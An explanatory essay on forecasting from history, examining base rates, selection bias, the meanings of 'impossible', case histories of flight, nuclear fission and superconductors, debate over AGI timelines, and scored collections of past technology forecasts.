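# Forecasting from past technological surprises and catastrophes, and the unequal attention to good and bad outcomes

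## How forecasters argue from history

Forecasting from history means estimating what will happen from what happened in similar cases. Insurers forecast house fires this way, and the method works well when there are many cases that are much alike. It is harder to use for rare or new events, such as a machine nobody has built or a disaster larger than any living person remembers, because few past cases resemble them and people disagree about which ones do. People still argue from history about these events, and two kinds of argument are especially common.

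One argument is that "experts called flight impossible too", so they may be wrong again. Forecasters use it to reply to an impossibility judgement, meaning an informed person's statement that something cannot be done, at all or within a stated time. P. E. Cleator, who founded the British Interplanetary Society, used it in the 1930s to defend space travel. A fellow member used it again in The Spectator's *Going Up* (1957), four months before the first satellite, against an Astronomer Royal who still thought space travel absurd.

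The other argument is "the Black Death shows what can happen". The philosopher Toby Ord (2020) made it in *Why we need worst-case thinking to prevent pandemics*, as Covid-19 was spreading. He estimates that the plague killed between 5% and 14% of the world's people, a figure reprinted in CuencaHighLife's *To understand pandemics, it is important to consider history's worst-case scenarios*. The argument is aimed at people who assume that nothing worse can happen than the worst event in recent memory.

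Both arguments show that something can happen, but not how likely it is. Experts can be wrong about what is possible, because they have been, and a disease can kill a large share of humanity, because one did. To estimate a probability, a forecaster has to count cases, including the ones nobody tells stories about.

### Reference classes and forgotten failures

A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster considers similar to the current one. The base rate is how often the outcome occurred in that set, per case or per year. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, observes in *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes* that most competitive forecasters start from reference classes rather than stories, because most stories are too specific to be probable and their chains of causes are too short and simple.

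Suppose experts judged 100 proposed inventions impossible, and 10 of them worked within fifty years. The 100 inventions are the reference class, and the base rate is 10%. A historian then writes a book about expert error that includes nine of the ten successes, because they are well known, and two of the ninety failures. In the book, 9 of the 11 "impossible" inventions worked, or 82%. This is called selection on the outcome. Choosing cases because of how they ended makes that ending look more common than it was. A careful reader still couldn't work out the base rate from the book, because the historian could have written the same book if there had been 990 failures and the base rate had been 1%.

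Suppose the same experts judged another 100 inventions feasible, and 60 of those worked. An invention they called feasible then had a 60% chance of working, compared with 10% for one they called impossible. Their judgements would carry a lot of information even though they had wrongly dismissed ten inventions. Carl Sagan made the general point in a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Bozo Quotes*: people laughed at Columbus, Fulton and the Wright brothers, "but they also laughed at Bozo the clown."

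Records of disasters have the same weakness, because people remember plagues that emptied cities and forget outbreaks that died out. Older records are also thinner, and Steinhardt suspects that this explains why catastrophes appear to become more frequent in the 1500s and again in the 1900s. An event that had permanently wiped out life on Earth would have left nobody to record it. Several authors infer from this an observation selection effect, a distortion that arises because only survivors can count past disasters. The philosopher Thomas (2024) disputes in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that this effect biases estimates of risk.

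Choosing a reference class also takes judgement. "Things that experts called impossible" includes both the aeroplane and every perpetual-motion machine. For some forecasts, no class fits well. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected reference classes for the risk of catastrophe from superhuman AI but acknowledged that such a system is "in a real sense unprecedented".

Forecasters also need to define the outcome. A historian who counts "collapses" may be counting state terminations, in which a state ends as a political unit. These need not involve mass death or the loss of a way of life, so their base rate is not a base rate for those outcomes. Base rates also depend on the size of the event. Steinhardt estimates that events killing a tenth of humanity happen at a rate of about 0.002 a year, a recurrence time (the average number of years between events of at least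 a given size) of 500 years. Pandemics and wars also appear to have a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of ever larger events falls slowly and a few events dominate the total. If so, the worst event on record is a poor guide to how bad a future one could be.

### Five meanings of "impossible"

Another problem with the first move is that "impossible" can mean at least five things: that something contradicts a proved theorem or a well-tested law, has no known mechanism, is beyond present engineering, costs too much, or won't happen soon. Later discoveries can overturn some of these claims much more easily than others.

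No discovery can overturn a correct proof, such as Pierre Wantzel's 1837 proof that no construction with compass and unmarked ruler trisects every angle. A law of physics rests on evidence, so new evidence could revise it. But any replacement has to agree with the old law wherever people have already tested it, which leaves perpetual motion about as unlikely as before.

Forecasters far more often go wrong in applying a law. In 1926 Professor A. W. Bickerton calculated that a gram of matter needs 15,180 calories to escape the Earth, while a gram of nitroglycerine yields fewer than 1,500, and he concluded that a shot at the Moon was basically impossible. The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, in *Profiles of the Future* (1962), pointed out that the fuel doesn't have to escape. It can burn close to the ground and pass its energy to a smaller payload, so a pound of payload needs at least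 ten pounds of explosive. The rocket equation gives a higher requirement. In it, starting mass divided by final mass equals e^(Δv/u), where Δv is the speed gained and u is the speed of the exhaust. With Bickerton's figures, and all the energy going into the exhaust, the ratio is about 24 to 1. The law he cited therefore allowed the trip, but only with far more fuel than payload.

A missing mechanism is the kind of obstacle that discovery is best at removing. The philosopher Auguste Comte wrote in 1835 that we could never know anything of the chemistry of the heavenly bodies. The spectroscope later allowed astronomers to read chemical composition from light, and Clarke notes that within half a century of Comte's death almost the whole of astronomy was astrophysics. Ernest Rutherford scorned atomic power, and the discovery of fission proved him wrong. The astronomer Simon Newcomb's famous verdict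 against flight also rested on a missing mechanism, at least as he worded it, because he ruled out machines made from "known" substances, machinery and forces. The reviewer in The Spectator remembered him as saying that flight was contrary to the laws of physics, which is a much stronger claim. Still, a missing mechanism may never be found. Newcomb thought that neutralising gravity might make flight practical, and Cleator's book raised the hope of doing so by electricity, but nobody has found a way.

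Sometimes people understand the principle of a machine but can't build it. According to Clarke, Charles Babbage had worked out the principles of automatic computing by 1819. He spent £17,000 of government money and much of his own fortune on his machine but never finished it, because nobody could yet cut the parts precisely enough. A dozen years after Babbage's death, a biographer wrote that it would "doubtless" remain a theoretical possibility forever. Better tools can overturn such a judgement without any new science, though in this case automatic computers became practical only in the 1940s, through the different technology of electronics.

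Whether a technology is too expensive depends partly on technique and partly on what someone will pay. A few years after the first aeroplanes flew, the astronomer William H. Pickering thought that a machine might carry one or two passengers across the Atlantic, but only at a price yacht owners could afford. Cheaper aircraft proved him wrong. For the long-range missile, the decisive change was in the willingness to spend. Clarke describes American and Soviet planners making the same calculation after 1945. A five-ton atomic bomb needed a rocket of about 200 tons, and the German V-2 weighed only 14. The Americans largely dropped long-range rockets for almost five years, while the Soviets built the 200-ton rocket.

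The weakest meaning of "impossible" is "not soon", and the passage of time alone can refute it. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime science, told a Senate committee in December 1945 that an accurate 3,000-mile rocket was "impossible for many years". The Soviet Union flew an intercontinental missile in August 1957. Whether Bush was wrong depends on whether twelve years counts as "many", and his forecast can't be scored because he gave no date.

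Speakers shift between these meanings, often within a sentence. Cornthwaite, in *Out of This World*, a 1953 New Zealand magazine article, wrote that space travel seemed impossible, "or at any rate" too remote to reach in a lifetime. A more instructive example is *Interplanetary Travel* (1936), a dismissive review of Cleator's book in *Nature* by Richard van der Riet Woolley, the future Astronomer Royal. Clarke quotes its opening, which calls the scheme fundamentally impractical and says the analogy with flight may be misleading. The rest of the review is more hedged, and its objections shift from a missing mechanism to scale and then timing. Woolley complained that chemical fuel was too weak, then that sending twenty tons to Venus and back would take a rocket of twenty million tons. He conceded that safe atomic energy would change the position, and concluded that the time was "not yet ripe".

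Woolley was too gloomy about rockets in general, and the Moon landings showed he was wrong that a ship would have no fuel to spare for braking. But the trip whose cost he estimated was a crewed return journey to another planet, which nobody has made. He also suggested that rockets might carry a spectrograph a hundred miles up to photograph the Sun's ultraviolet light. Anyone who cites him as an expert who called something impossible should specify which claim they mean.

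### Failures of nerve and failures of imagination

Clarke sorted such errors into two kinds. In a failure of nerve, the forecaster has all the relevant facts but cannot see the inescapable conclusion they point to. In a failure of imagination, the forecaster handles the known facts correctly, but the vital ones are still undiscovered and he won't admit that they might exist. Clarke thought failures of nerve were more common and more blameworthy.

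Clarke's best example of failed nerve is a 1941 paper by the Canadian astronomer J. W. Campbell, who calculated that a rocket would have to weigh a million tons at take-off to carry one pound to the Moon and back. Clarke put the correct figure at very roughly one ton. Campbell's mathematics was fine, but he had assumed a wasteful path and an acceleration so low that the rocket would burn most of its fuel fighting gravity near the ground. Better calculations had been in print for years. Clarke's example of failed imagination is X-rays, which forecasters could not have predicted by being bolder because no one had imagined them before 1895.

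The distinction is useful to a forecaster because checking can prevent only one of the errors. Anyone in 1941 could have compared Campbell's assumptions with Robert Goddard's paper, which the Smithsonian Institution had published. No similar check in 1890 would have turned up X-rays. A forecaster can allow for undiscovered facts only by leaving some probability for them, and cannot work out from history how much to leave in a particular case.

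Clarke's categories are less distinct than he made them sound. People call a conclusion "inescapable" only in hindsight. Clarke accused Newcomb of lacking the courage to face the facts of aeronautics, but he also wrote that Newcomb didn't understand the science, which is ignorance and needs a different remedy. Campbell seems mainly not to have read the relevant work.

Clarke's first law has even weaker support. It holds that a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right when he calls something possible and very probably wrong when he calls it impossible. This is a claim about base rates, but Clarke had no count of all such judgments, right and wrong. He said he found it most instructive to see where earlier prophets had failed, so he collected cases where they had wrongly dismissed a technology. Such a collection leaves out predictions that were too optimistic, including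 some of his own. In a lecture from around 1970, he expected ultra-intelligent machines "probably" by 2001.

He was at least careful about what his book claimed. In the introduction, reproduced in *Quotes* (Arsov, 2025), he says that his only concern is "with what, not with when". People who cite him to argue that some technology is close are attributing to the book a claim about timing that he chose not to make.

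### Sooner than expected, and better than expected

Forecasters sometimes call the aeroplane a "positive" surprise. The word conflates whether a capability arrived sooner than informed people expected with whether its arrival was good.

Unexpected feasibility means that a capability works, or works much earlier than expected, after informed people had judged it impossible or remote. Whether progress itself sped up is a separate question, because steady progress can surprise experts who weren't watching the trend. A discontinuity is a jump in a measured trend, expressed as the years of earlier progress it equals. If a record had been rising by two units a year and then rises by twenty at once, the discontinuity is ten years.

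An unexpected event is a good or bad surprise depending on whether it makes people better or worse off, which may have nothing to do with whether a technology is feasible. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, had told the government that the V-2 was only a propaganda rumour, but the rocket was a remarkable technical success, and it fell on London. Science News lists chlorofluorocarbons, DDT and plastics among the things scientists failed to see clearly. These products did their jobs, and the surprise was the environmental damage. A plague can be a bad surprise without involving any invention.

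Someone who fears that a new technology will come early and do great harm therefore needs two estimates. If the chance of early arrival is 30%, and the chance of disaster given early arrival is 20%, the chance of both is 6%. The story about flight is relevant only to the first estimate, and the Black Death is relevant mainly to how bad a disaster could be. Clarke kept feasibility and harm separate, promising in his foreword "very undesirable possibilities" along with some "desirable impossibilities". Woolley did too, in his way. He thought Cleator's rockets impractical but still wrote that, provided other countries' ministries were equally indifferent, everyone should be "profoundly thankful" that the Air Ministry had ignored them.

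People imagine bad surprises more easily than good ones. When researchers ask people about their country's future, people in many countries name more bad events than good ones, a tendency known as collective negativity bias. This may be an error, or it may be reasonable caution if the worst events do more harm than the best ones do good. To judge which it is, forecasters need evidence about how often each kind of event happens and how much is at stake, and how easily people can imagine an event is poor evidence of either.

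## Flight, nuclear energy and superconductors: case histories of expert error

Aeroplanes, nuclear reactors and high-temperature superconductors all worked after informed people had doubted them, and forecasters often cite those doubts as examples of expert error. Many of the doubters explained their reasoning, so readers can check which step was wrong. Several also made narrower claims than people now remember.

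### Newcomb's case against the flying machine

In *Is the Airship Coming?*, a magazine article from September 1901, the astronomer Simon Newcomb argued that carrying even one man through the air would require "some new metal or some new force". He thought that a watchmaker would build the first successful flyer and that it would carry nothing heavier than an insect. He wrote about flight again in *The Independent* on 22 October 1903, eight weeks before the Wright brothers flew, and reworked the material for a chapter of his book *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906).

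Newcomb's main argument was that larger flying machines are harder to keep in the air. Doubling every dimension of a machine increases its weight eightfold but its wing area only fourfold, so each square foot of wing has to hold up twice as much. This is why insects fly easily and a condor, as he put it, flies with difficulty after a large meal. To overcome this, he wanted a metal sheet twenty metres square and a millimetre thick that was as stiff as a board and weighed no more than a ton. A steel sheet of that size weighs about three tons and sags under its own weight.

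The scaling law is correct and still applies to aircraft, but it doesn't set a maximum size. Lift is proportional to wing area times the square of the speed, so the doubled machine can carry its eightfold weight by flying about 41% faster. If the ratio of lift to drag stays the same, this takes about eleven times the power. Whether a machine can carry a man therefore depends on how much an engine weighs per horsepower and how much drag the wings create. Newcomb explained in the same chapter that a fast enough plane could bear any weight, but he never worked out the numbers for a machine with a man aboard. He wrote only that we "may well hesitate" to say that any size would do.

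Newcomb also overlooked an 1896 flight in which Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, flew a steam-powered model weighing about 25 pounds for more than half a mile. That flight is hard to reconcile with Newcomb's prediction that the first successful flyer would carry nothing heavier than an insect. He did discuss the inventor Hiram Maxim, whose machine had lifted itself off its rails. Because Maxim hadn't followed up the experiment, Newcomb reasoned that the difficulties must be insurmountable, but inventors also stop when they run out of money.

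Newcomb's objections about safety were weaker still. He imagined a pilot travelling at several hundred feet per second, who would fall "a dead mass" as soon as he stopped. The Wrights used large wings and flew slowly. Their first flight covered 120 feet in twelve seconds, or about 7 miles per hour over the ground, into a strong wind. An aeroplane can also glide down if its engine fails, as the Wrights knew from flying gliders since 1900. They did not need the missing metal because they stiffened their wings with wooden struts and wire, braced like a bridge.

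People who quote Newcomb often leave out his qualifications. He wrote in The Independent, according to Today in Science History, that the twentieth century was "quite likely" to see natural forces that would carry people between continents faster than any bird. He doubted machines made of steel, cloth and wire and powered by steam or electricity. A Utah newspaper's summary, *The Prospects for Flying*, fairly called this outlook "very gloomy". A few years later, Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* said he had "branded" the aeroplane a mechanical absurdity.

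But Newcomb's claim was wrong even with its qualifications, because the Wrights flew with known materials, machinery and power. By October 1905 they had flown 24 miles in a single flight. In his 1906 book, Newcomb still called the case against flying long distances with known means as complete as the demonstration of any physical fact could be. Few people outside Ohio believed the Wrights at the time, which may explain why he let the sentence stand.

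### Kelvin, The New York Times and Wilbur Wright

Collections of bad predictions quote the physicist Lord Kelvin as saying in 1895 that "heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible", but they give no traceable source. A letter from December 1896 is better documented. In it, Kelvin declined to join the Aeronautical Society because he had not "the smallest molecule of faith" in aerial navigation other than ballooning. He gave no argument for this view, so its premises can't be checked.

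In an essay for Natural History, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson quotes a New York Times editorial of 10 December 1903 that urged Langley to stop wasting his time and money on airships. Langley's full-sized machine had just crashed for the second time. The Wrights' flight a week later makes the editorial look foolish, but it was advice to a 69-year-old scientist about how to spend his remaining years, and Langley never did fly. An editorial in the same newspaper on 9 October had gone much further, suggesting that a working flying machine might take between one million and ten million years. The writer reached this figure, apparently as a joke, by analogy with the evolution of birds' wings.

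Tyson also repeats the story that Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that nobody would fly for another fifty years. Wilbur told this story himself in a speech in France in 1908, but in Fred Kelly's biography, which Orville authorised, the figure is a thousand years. In both versions, he made the forecast after a miserable summer in which the brothers' glider had produced far less lift than published tables had led them to expect. His pessimism was sincere but rested on bad data, which the brothers replaced that autumn by building a wind tunnel and measuring wing shapes themselves. Their next glider flew well, and by 1903 they had calculated how much thrust they needed and built an engine with more than enough power.

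Some of the statements in Tyson's essay weren't errors. Richard Haldane, the British war secretary, told Parliament in 1909 that the aeroplane might one day do great things but that, for war, "it is not so at present". That was a fair description of the aeroplanes of 1909. An Italian pilot dropped the first bomb from an aeroplane in late 1911.

### What Rutherford meant by "moonshine"

Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, spoke about splitting atoms at a scientific meeting in Leicester on 11 September 1933. Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on a physics blog, reproduces the next day's report in the Times. Rutherford said that a proton hitting an atom might release much more energy than it supplied, but that "on the average" experimenters couldn't expect to gain energy this way. He said anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of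 atoms was "talking moonshine".

On average, splitting nuclei with protons used far more energy than it released. In 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, working in Rutherford's laboratory, had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts (MeV), while a proton carried about half an MeV. But only about one proton in a hundred million split a nucleus, so the experimenters had to use roughly 50 million MeV to get 17 MeV back, about three million times as much. Backreaction compares producing energy this way to making antimatter at the particle-physics laboratory CERN and burning it as fuel.

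Rutherford assumed in his calculation that the experimenter has to supply every projectile. If each reaction releases the projectiles for the next one, the energy needed to fire the first hardly matters. James Chadwick had already discovered a suitable projectile, the neutron, in Rutherford's laboratory in 1932. It has no electric charge, so a nucleus doesn't repel it.

Historians disagree about how far Rutherford's scepticism went. In one report, he limited it to the means and knowledge then available. But according to a passage from A. S. Eve's 1939 biography, reprinted in a footnote to Szilard's *Reminiscences* (1968), he doubted that physicists were "likely ever" to control atomic energy well enough for it to have commercial value, a broad forecast that proved wrong.

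The historian John Jenkin has a different explanation, summarised by Backreaction. He argues that Rutherford saw that neutrons might release nuclear energy, dreaded the weapon that could follow, and talked the idea down to delay it. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also describes Rutherford as fearing the release of this energy before people had learned to live in peace. If Jenkin is right, "moonshine" is not evidence of how well experts forecast, because Rutherford wasn't giving his real opinion. But Rutherford would have used the same words if he had believed them, and he could have privately feared atomic weapons while thinking them unlikely.

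Newspapers dropped the qualifications almost at once. Two days after the speech, the Ashburton Guardian in New Zealand printed a cable, *Splitting the Atom* (1933), which reported that experiments had proved hopes of releasing atomic energy to be moonshine. Campbell warns in *Quotes By and About Rutherford* that such quotations "alter with time and country".

### Szilard's chain reaction and Fermi's ten per cent

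Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany that spring, was in London when he read about Rutherford's speech. He recalled that the idea came to him as he was crossing Southampton Row. If an element emitted two neutrons for each one it absorbed, a large enough mass of it could sustain a chain reaction.

Suppose each reaction causes, on average, k further reactions. After n generations, one reaction has led to kⁿ reactions. If k is below 1, the process dies out, and if k is exactly 1, it runs steadily, as in a reactor. If k is 2, eighty generations produce about 10²⁴ reactions, enough to use up about half a kilogram of uranium. The mass has to be large because neutrons escape through the surface, and a bigger lump has less surface relative to its volume.

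Szilard didn't know which element could sustain a chain reaction. He first suspected beryllium, which looked unstable only because a published figure for the mass of helium was wrong. He applied for a patent in 1934, mentioning uranium and thorium among the unstable elements, and assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He couldn't interest other physicists, and Patrick Blackett told him that he would have no luck with "such fantastic ideas" in England, though he might in Russia. Szilard believed in the chain reaction more strongly than anyone, but after further failures, this time with indium, he gave up and wrote to the Admiralty on 21 December 1938 to withdraw the patent. The next day a German journal received the paper in which Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann reported the experiment that revealed nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium by neutrons, which made the chain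 reaction possible.

Szilard heard the news in January 1939 and saw that fission probably released neutrons. He asked the physicist Isidor Rabi to tell Enrico Fermi, then at Columbia University, that a bomb might be possible and that physicists should keep the matter secret. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" When Rabi and Szilard asked him why, he said there was a "remote possibility" that fission released neutrons and that a chain reaction could follow. Rabi asked what "remote" meant, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it".

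This exchange comes from Szilard, who recounted it on tape some twenty years later. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It*, a 2025 book about the dangers of AI, simplifies the story. It goes straight from Szilard's idea in 1933 to Fermi's "Nuts!", as though Fermi had rejected the chain reaction in principle. In Szilard's account, the two were more than five years apart, and fission was discovered in between. By that account, Fermi had also already thought of neutron emission himself and discussed it at a meeting in Washington, so "Nuts!" may have been partly a response to the idea of secrecy. On the website, Fermi also loses the argument over publication. He did agree to a delay at first, but after a French group published its results in March 1939 he insisted on publishing, and the Columbia papers appeared in April.

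Giving an idea a 10% chance is very different from calling it impossible. Someone who gives each of ten ideas a 10% chance should expect one to work, so a single success doesn't show that the estimate was bad. Evidence can also change a 10% estimate. Suppose an experiment gives a result that is twenty times likelier if chain reactions are feasible than if they aren't. Odds of 1 to 9 then become 20 to 9, a probability of 69%, whereas a forecaster who started at zero would still be at zero. And a 10% chance can justify action. If a precaution costs $1 and would prevent a loss of $100, it is worth taking whenever the chance of that loss is above 1%.

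Fermi acted on his ten per cent estimate by setting up an experiment to look for the neutrons. He thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it was to assume the worst and prepare.

Fermi's defenders argue that 10% was not too low, because uranium had lain in the ground for billions of years without exploding. *If Anyone Builds It* replies that engineers can arrange atoms in ways that nature doesn't. That is a good reason not to say "impossible", but it doesn't show that 10% was unreasonable before anyone had detected a neutron from fission. The defenders' argument also has a problem, because chain reactions do occur in nature. In 1972 French scientists found the remains of one that had run about two billion years earlier in a uranium deposit in Gabon.

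### From the first neutrons to the 1942 reactor

Szilard borrowed $2,000, rented a gram of radium and, with Walter Zinn, looked for the neutrons at Columbia on 3 March 1939. They saw them in one afternoon, and Fermi found them too in a separate experiment. The results confirmed that fission releases neutrons, which Fermi had thought unlikely. They didn't yet show that a chain reaction would work, because uranium and the materials around it can absorb neutrons without undergoing fission.

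Slow neutrons are much better than fast ones at splitting the rare form of uranium that sustains a reaction, so the experimenters needed a light material to slow them down. Fermi, Szilard and Herbert Anderson tried water and concluded that it would probably work. The physicist George Placzek told them they were wrong, because water absorbs too many neutrons, and if they used less of it, the uranium would absorb more. Szilard then turned to graphite, and his calculations in July 1939 looked promising.

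Szilard drafted a letter to President Roosevelt, dated 2 August, and Albert Einstein signed it. A government committee met in October, and Columbia eventually received $6,000. Much larger sums followed once the project became a wartime priority. On 2 December 1942, in a squash court at the University of Chicago, Fermi's team brought a pile of graphite and uranium to a k just above 1. Nuclear weapons followed in 1945 and were far more powerful than earlier explosives.

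The pile's success didn't surprise the people who built it. Smaller test piles had shown that summer that k could exceed 1, and as the team added layers to the full pile, Fermi used the neutron counts to predict which layer would make the chain reaction self-sustaining. The experts were uncertain until they could measure neutron production, after which they could forecast the result quite precisely.

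### Superconductors above 30 kelvin

A superconductor carries electric current with no resistance, but only when it is cold enough. The first one discovered, mercury, works below 4.2 kelvin (K), about four degrees above absolute zero. Grace (2020), who studied historical jumps in technology for the research group AI Impacts, writes that a theory published in 1957 explained the effect, and people came to think it ruled out superconductivity above about 30 K. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducts at around 30 K. In 1987 a related ceramic superconducted above 90 K, and by 1988 the record was about 125 K.

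In the 1957 BCS theory, named after John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer, vibrations of the crystal bind electrons into pairs. In the theory's simplest form, the highest temperature at which a material superconducts is about 1.13 × Θ × e^(−1/λ), where Θ is a temperature that measures how fast the crystal vibrates and λ is the strength of the attraction between electrons. If Θ is 300 K and λ is 0.4, the material superconducts up to about 28 K.

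The 30 K limit came from the values of Θ and λ that seemed plausible for metals, and from arguments that a much stronger attraction would make the crystal unstable, not from this formula itself. Even William McMillan's well-known 1968 calculation gave different maximum temperatures for different families of materials, including about 40 K for one of them.

The ceiling failed in two ways. The ceramics appear to bind their electrons by something other than the crystal vibrations in the theory, so the limit didn't apply to them. Later materials exceeded 30 K through the theory's own mechanism. Magnesium diboride reached 39 K in 2001. In 2015 hydrogen sulphide, squeezed to more than a million atmospheres, reached about 203 K, because its light hydrogen atoms vibrate very fast, which raises Θ.

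The superconductor case is less well documented as an example of expert error than flight or fission. Grace attributes the 30 K limit to a general understanding of the theory and doesn't quote a physicist who asserted it. She considers the 1986 ceramic surprising mainly because of its material, since its superconducting temperature was not far above the existing trend. The large jump in temperature came a year later, when researchers already knew that this type of material was worth exploring.

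### Can the builders see it coming?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drew a general lesson from the errors of Wilbur Wright and Fermi in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Yudkowsky was answering people who wanted to wait for a clear sign that AGI was close before working on its safety.

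Yudkowsky argues from history that important inventions often seem decades away when they are only a few years off, even to the people who will build them. Two years before he flew, Wilbur Wright said flight was fifty years away. Fermi was 90% confident that uranium couldn't sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he ran one. People further from the work know even less, because progress depends on what the best-informed group knows. Yudkowsky thinks experts who say "fifty years" usually mean that they can't see how to build the thing with their present tools, and they can feel that way whether success is fifty years away or two. He adds that the phrase isn't a sign that success is near, since people have also said it when it was true.

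The other part of the argument concerns social pressure. In a 1968 experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley, smoke filled a room where students were answering a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky attributes this to the fear of looking foolish, and argues that a fire alarm helps because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He expected the evidence for AGI to be more like smoke, always open to dispute.

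Yudkowsky also described asking a panel of AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, one named high scores on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to. That forecast seems to have held for the two years, but by mid-2019 language models were scoring about 90%.

Yudkowsky's historical examples are weaker than his essay makes them look. Wilbur Wright's remark is a recollection of a bad week, and within months he had measurements that changed his mind. Fermi's ten per cent may have been a sensible estimate. Yudkowsky also says that Fermi later put nuclear energy fifty years away, but admits that he didn't keep the citation. He accepts that Fermi knew what was coming by the last three months. The cases support the claim that builders can be badly wrong a few years ahead, but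 not the claim that success surprises them on the day.

One reader responded to the essay with an analogy to rolling a twenty-sided die. Someone who keeps rolling until a 1 comes up should always expect to need twenty more rolls, even just before the roll that succeeds. Similarly, if a technology has a constant 5% chance of a breakthrough each year, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would give an expected wait of twenty years every year until it happened. About one time in ten, the breakthrough would come within two years of a given forecast. The analogy supports Yudkowsky's practical advice, because the breakthrough comes without warning. But it also shows that experts can reason correctly and still predict a wait of decades just before success, so such stories are poor evidence that experts are biased.

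Other readers questioned the choice of stories. Since the mid-twentieth century, experts have said commercial fusion power is about thirty years away, although supporters of fusion blame the delay on a lack of money. Another reader thought Yudkowsky gave too little weight to the absence of visible progress, which is some evidence, though weak, that AGI is far off.

The fire alarm comparison drew criticism too. People leave buildings when an alarm rings partly because they practised doing so at school. If that is why they leave, AI researchers could agree in advance which results should change their plans, and practise treating those results as an alarm. Grace argued in a later reply that groups often respond to uncertain dangers without anything like a fire alarm. These objections seem right about how groups come to act, but they don't address Yudkowsky's point that people who don't know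 how to build something are poorly placed to predict when others will.

### What case histories can and cannot show

Some of the most popular stories of expert error seem to be untrue. Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, supposedly said in 1943 that there was a world market for about five computers, but nobody has found a record of it. The story may come from his son, who told shareholders in 1953 that IBM had expected five orders for a new machine and got eighteen. Charles Duell, the US patent commissioner, supposedly announced in 1899 that everything had already been invented. That claim also lacks a source, and it would have put him at odds with his staff. Tyson's essay quotes a principal examiner at the Patent Office who predicted in December 1900 that the airship, by which he meant balloons, would be "the conveyance of the century".

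A well-documented case can show how a judgement failed. Newcomb treated a scaling law as a size limit without calculating where the limit lay. Rutherford assumed in his calculations that every projectile had to come from outside, and those who set a 30 K ceiling for superconductors assumed ordinary metals. Each reasoned correctly about one approach, then ruled out the others or seemed to. When someone judges a technology impossible, a forecaster can ask what design the judgement assumes and whether anyone has done the calculations. These questions would have helped with Newcomb's judgement in 1903, but less with superconductors, which, like Clarke's example of X-rays, depended on something still undiscovered.

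These cases can't show how often experts are wrong when they reject an idea, and the same histories include correct rejections that are rarely retold. Newcomb correctly sided with the scientists who ridiculed a Congress-funded scheme to make rain in Texas by exploding dynamite. Placzek was right that ordinary water and natural uranium wouldn't sustain a chain reaction. Szilard's one famous success came after several ideas that didn't work, including chain reactions in beryllium and indium.

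Overoptimistic forecasts are just as easy to find. Tyson recalls that, according to The Wall Street Journal, most experts in 1967 expected a crewed landing on Mars by 1985. He also recalls that the rocket engineer Robert Truax forecast in 1980 that 50,000 people would be living and working in space by 2000, when the actual number was three.

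## Collections of old technology forecasts, scored

A researcher can measure how often forecasters are wrong by checking every forecast in an old source against what happened, so that dull successes and forgotten failures count as much as famous errors. In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, George Wise (1976) did this for predictions Americans made in those years. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to coming true. General technical expertise improved accuracy slightly at best, and expertise in the particular subject didn't improve it at all. Predictions of a technology's effects were less accurate than predictions of the technology itself. Forecasts of no change were about as accurate as forecasts of change.

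### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute published a list of one hundred technical innovations they thought "very likely" by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Richard Albright had eight experts score the list. Each expert rated every forecast 1 ("bingo"), 2 ("okay"), 3 ("not yet"), 4 ("oops") or 5 ("what?"). About 45% of the forecasts had an average rating of 2 or lower, which counted as accurate.

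The rule is strict enough to fail a forecast that most of the panel thought had come true. If five judges rate a forecast 2 and three rate it 3, the average is about 2.4 and the forecast fails. Andy Hines, who runs a graduate programme in forecasting at the University of Houston, still got a similar result when he scored the same hundred forecasts alone. He judged that 49% had clearly happened by 2000 and another 25% had come close.

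The results varied much more by field than by judge. Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields. About 80% of those on computers and communication were right, but in every other field, including health, transport and aerospace, the figure was 50% or less. The judges gave some of their best marks to the forecasts of cheap worldwide communication and satellite broadcasts received at home, and some of their worst to those of human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. Albright suggests that computing was easier to forecast because its costs were already falling steadily in 1967. The economist John Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, thinks the Hudson Institute assumed that materials, transport and medicines would keep changing at their historic pace, but they slowed down. Electronics was the one large area that changed faster than this assumption implied.

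Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that a responsible person could argue for the "great likelihood" of each innovation, and that they would probably agree about 90–95% of them. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, considers reading "great likelihood" as something like 65–90%, but rejects this because the same book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations, which Kahn and Wiener called even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1 are probabilities between 17% and 83%, so each of the hundred "very likely" innovations should have had a chance above 83%. At least 83 of them should have arrived, but about 45 did.

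### Why one study found 14% and another 76%

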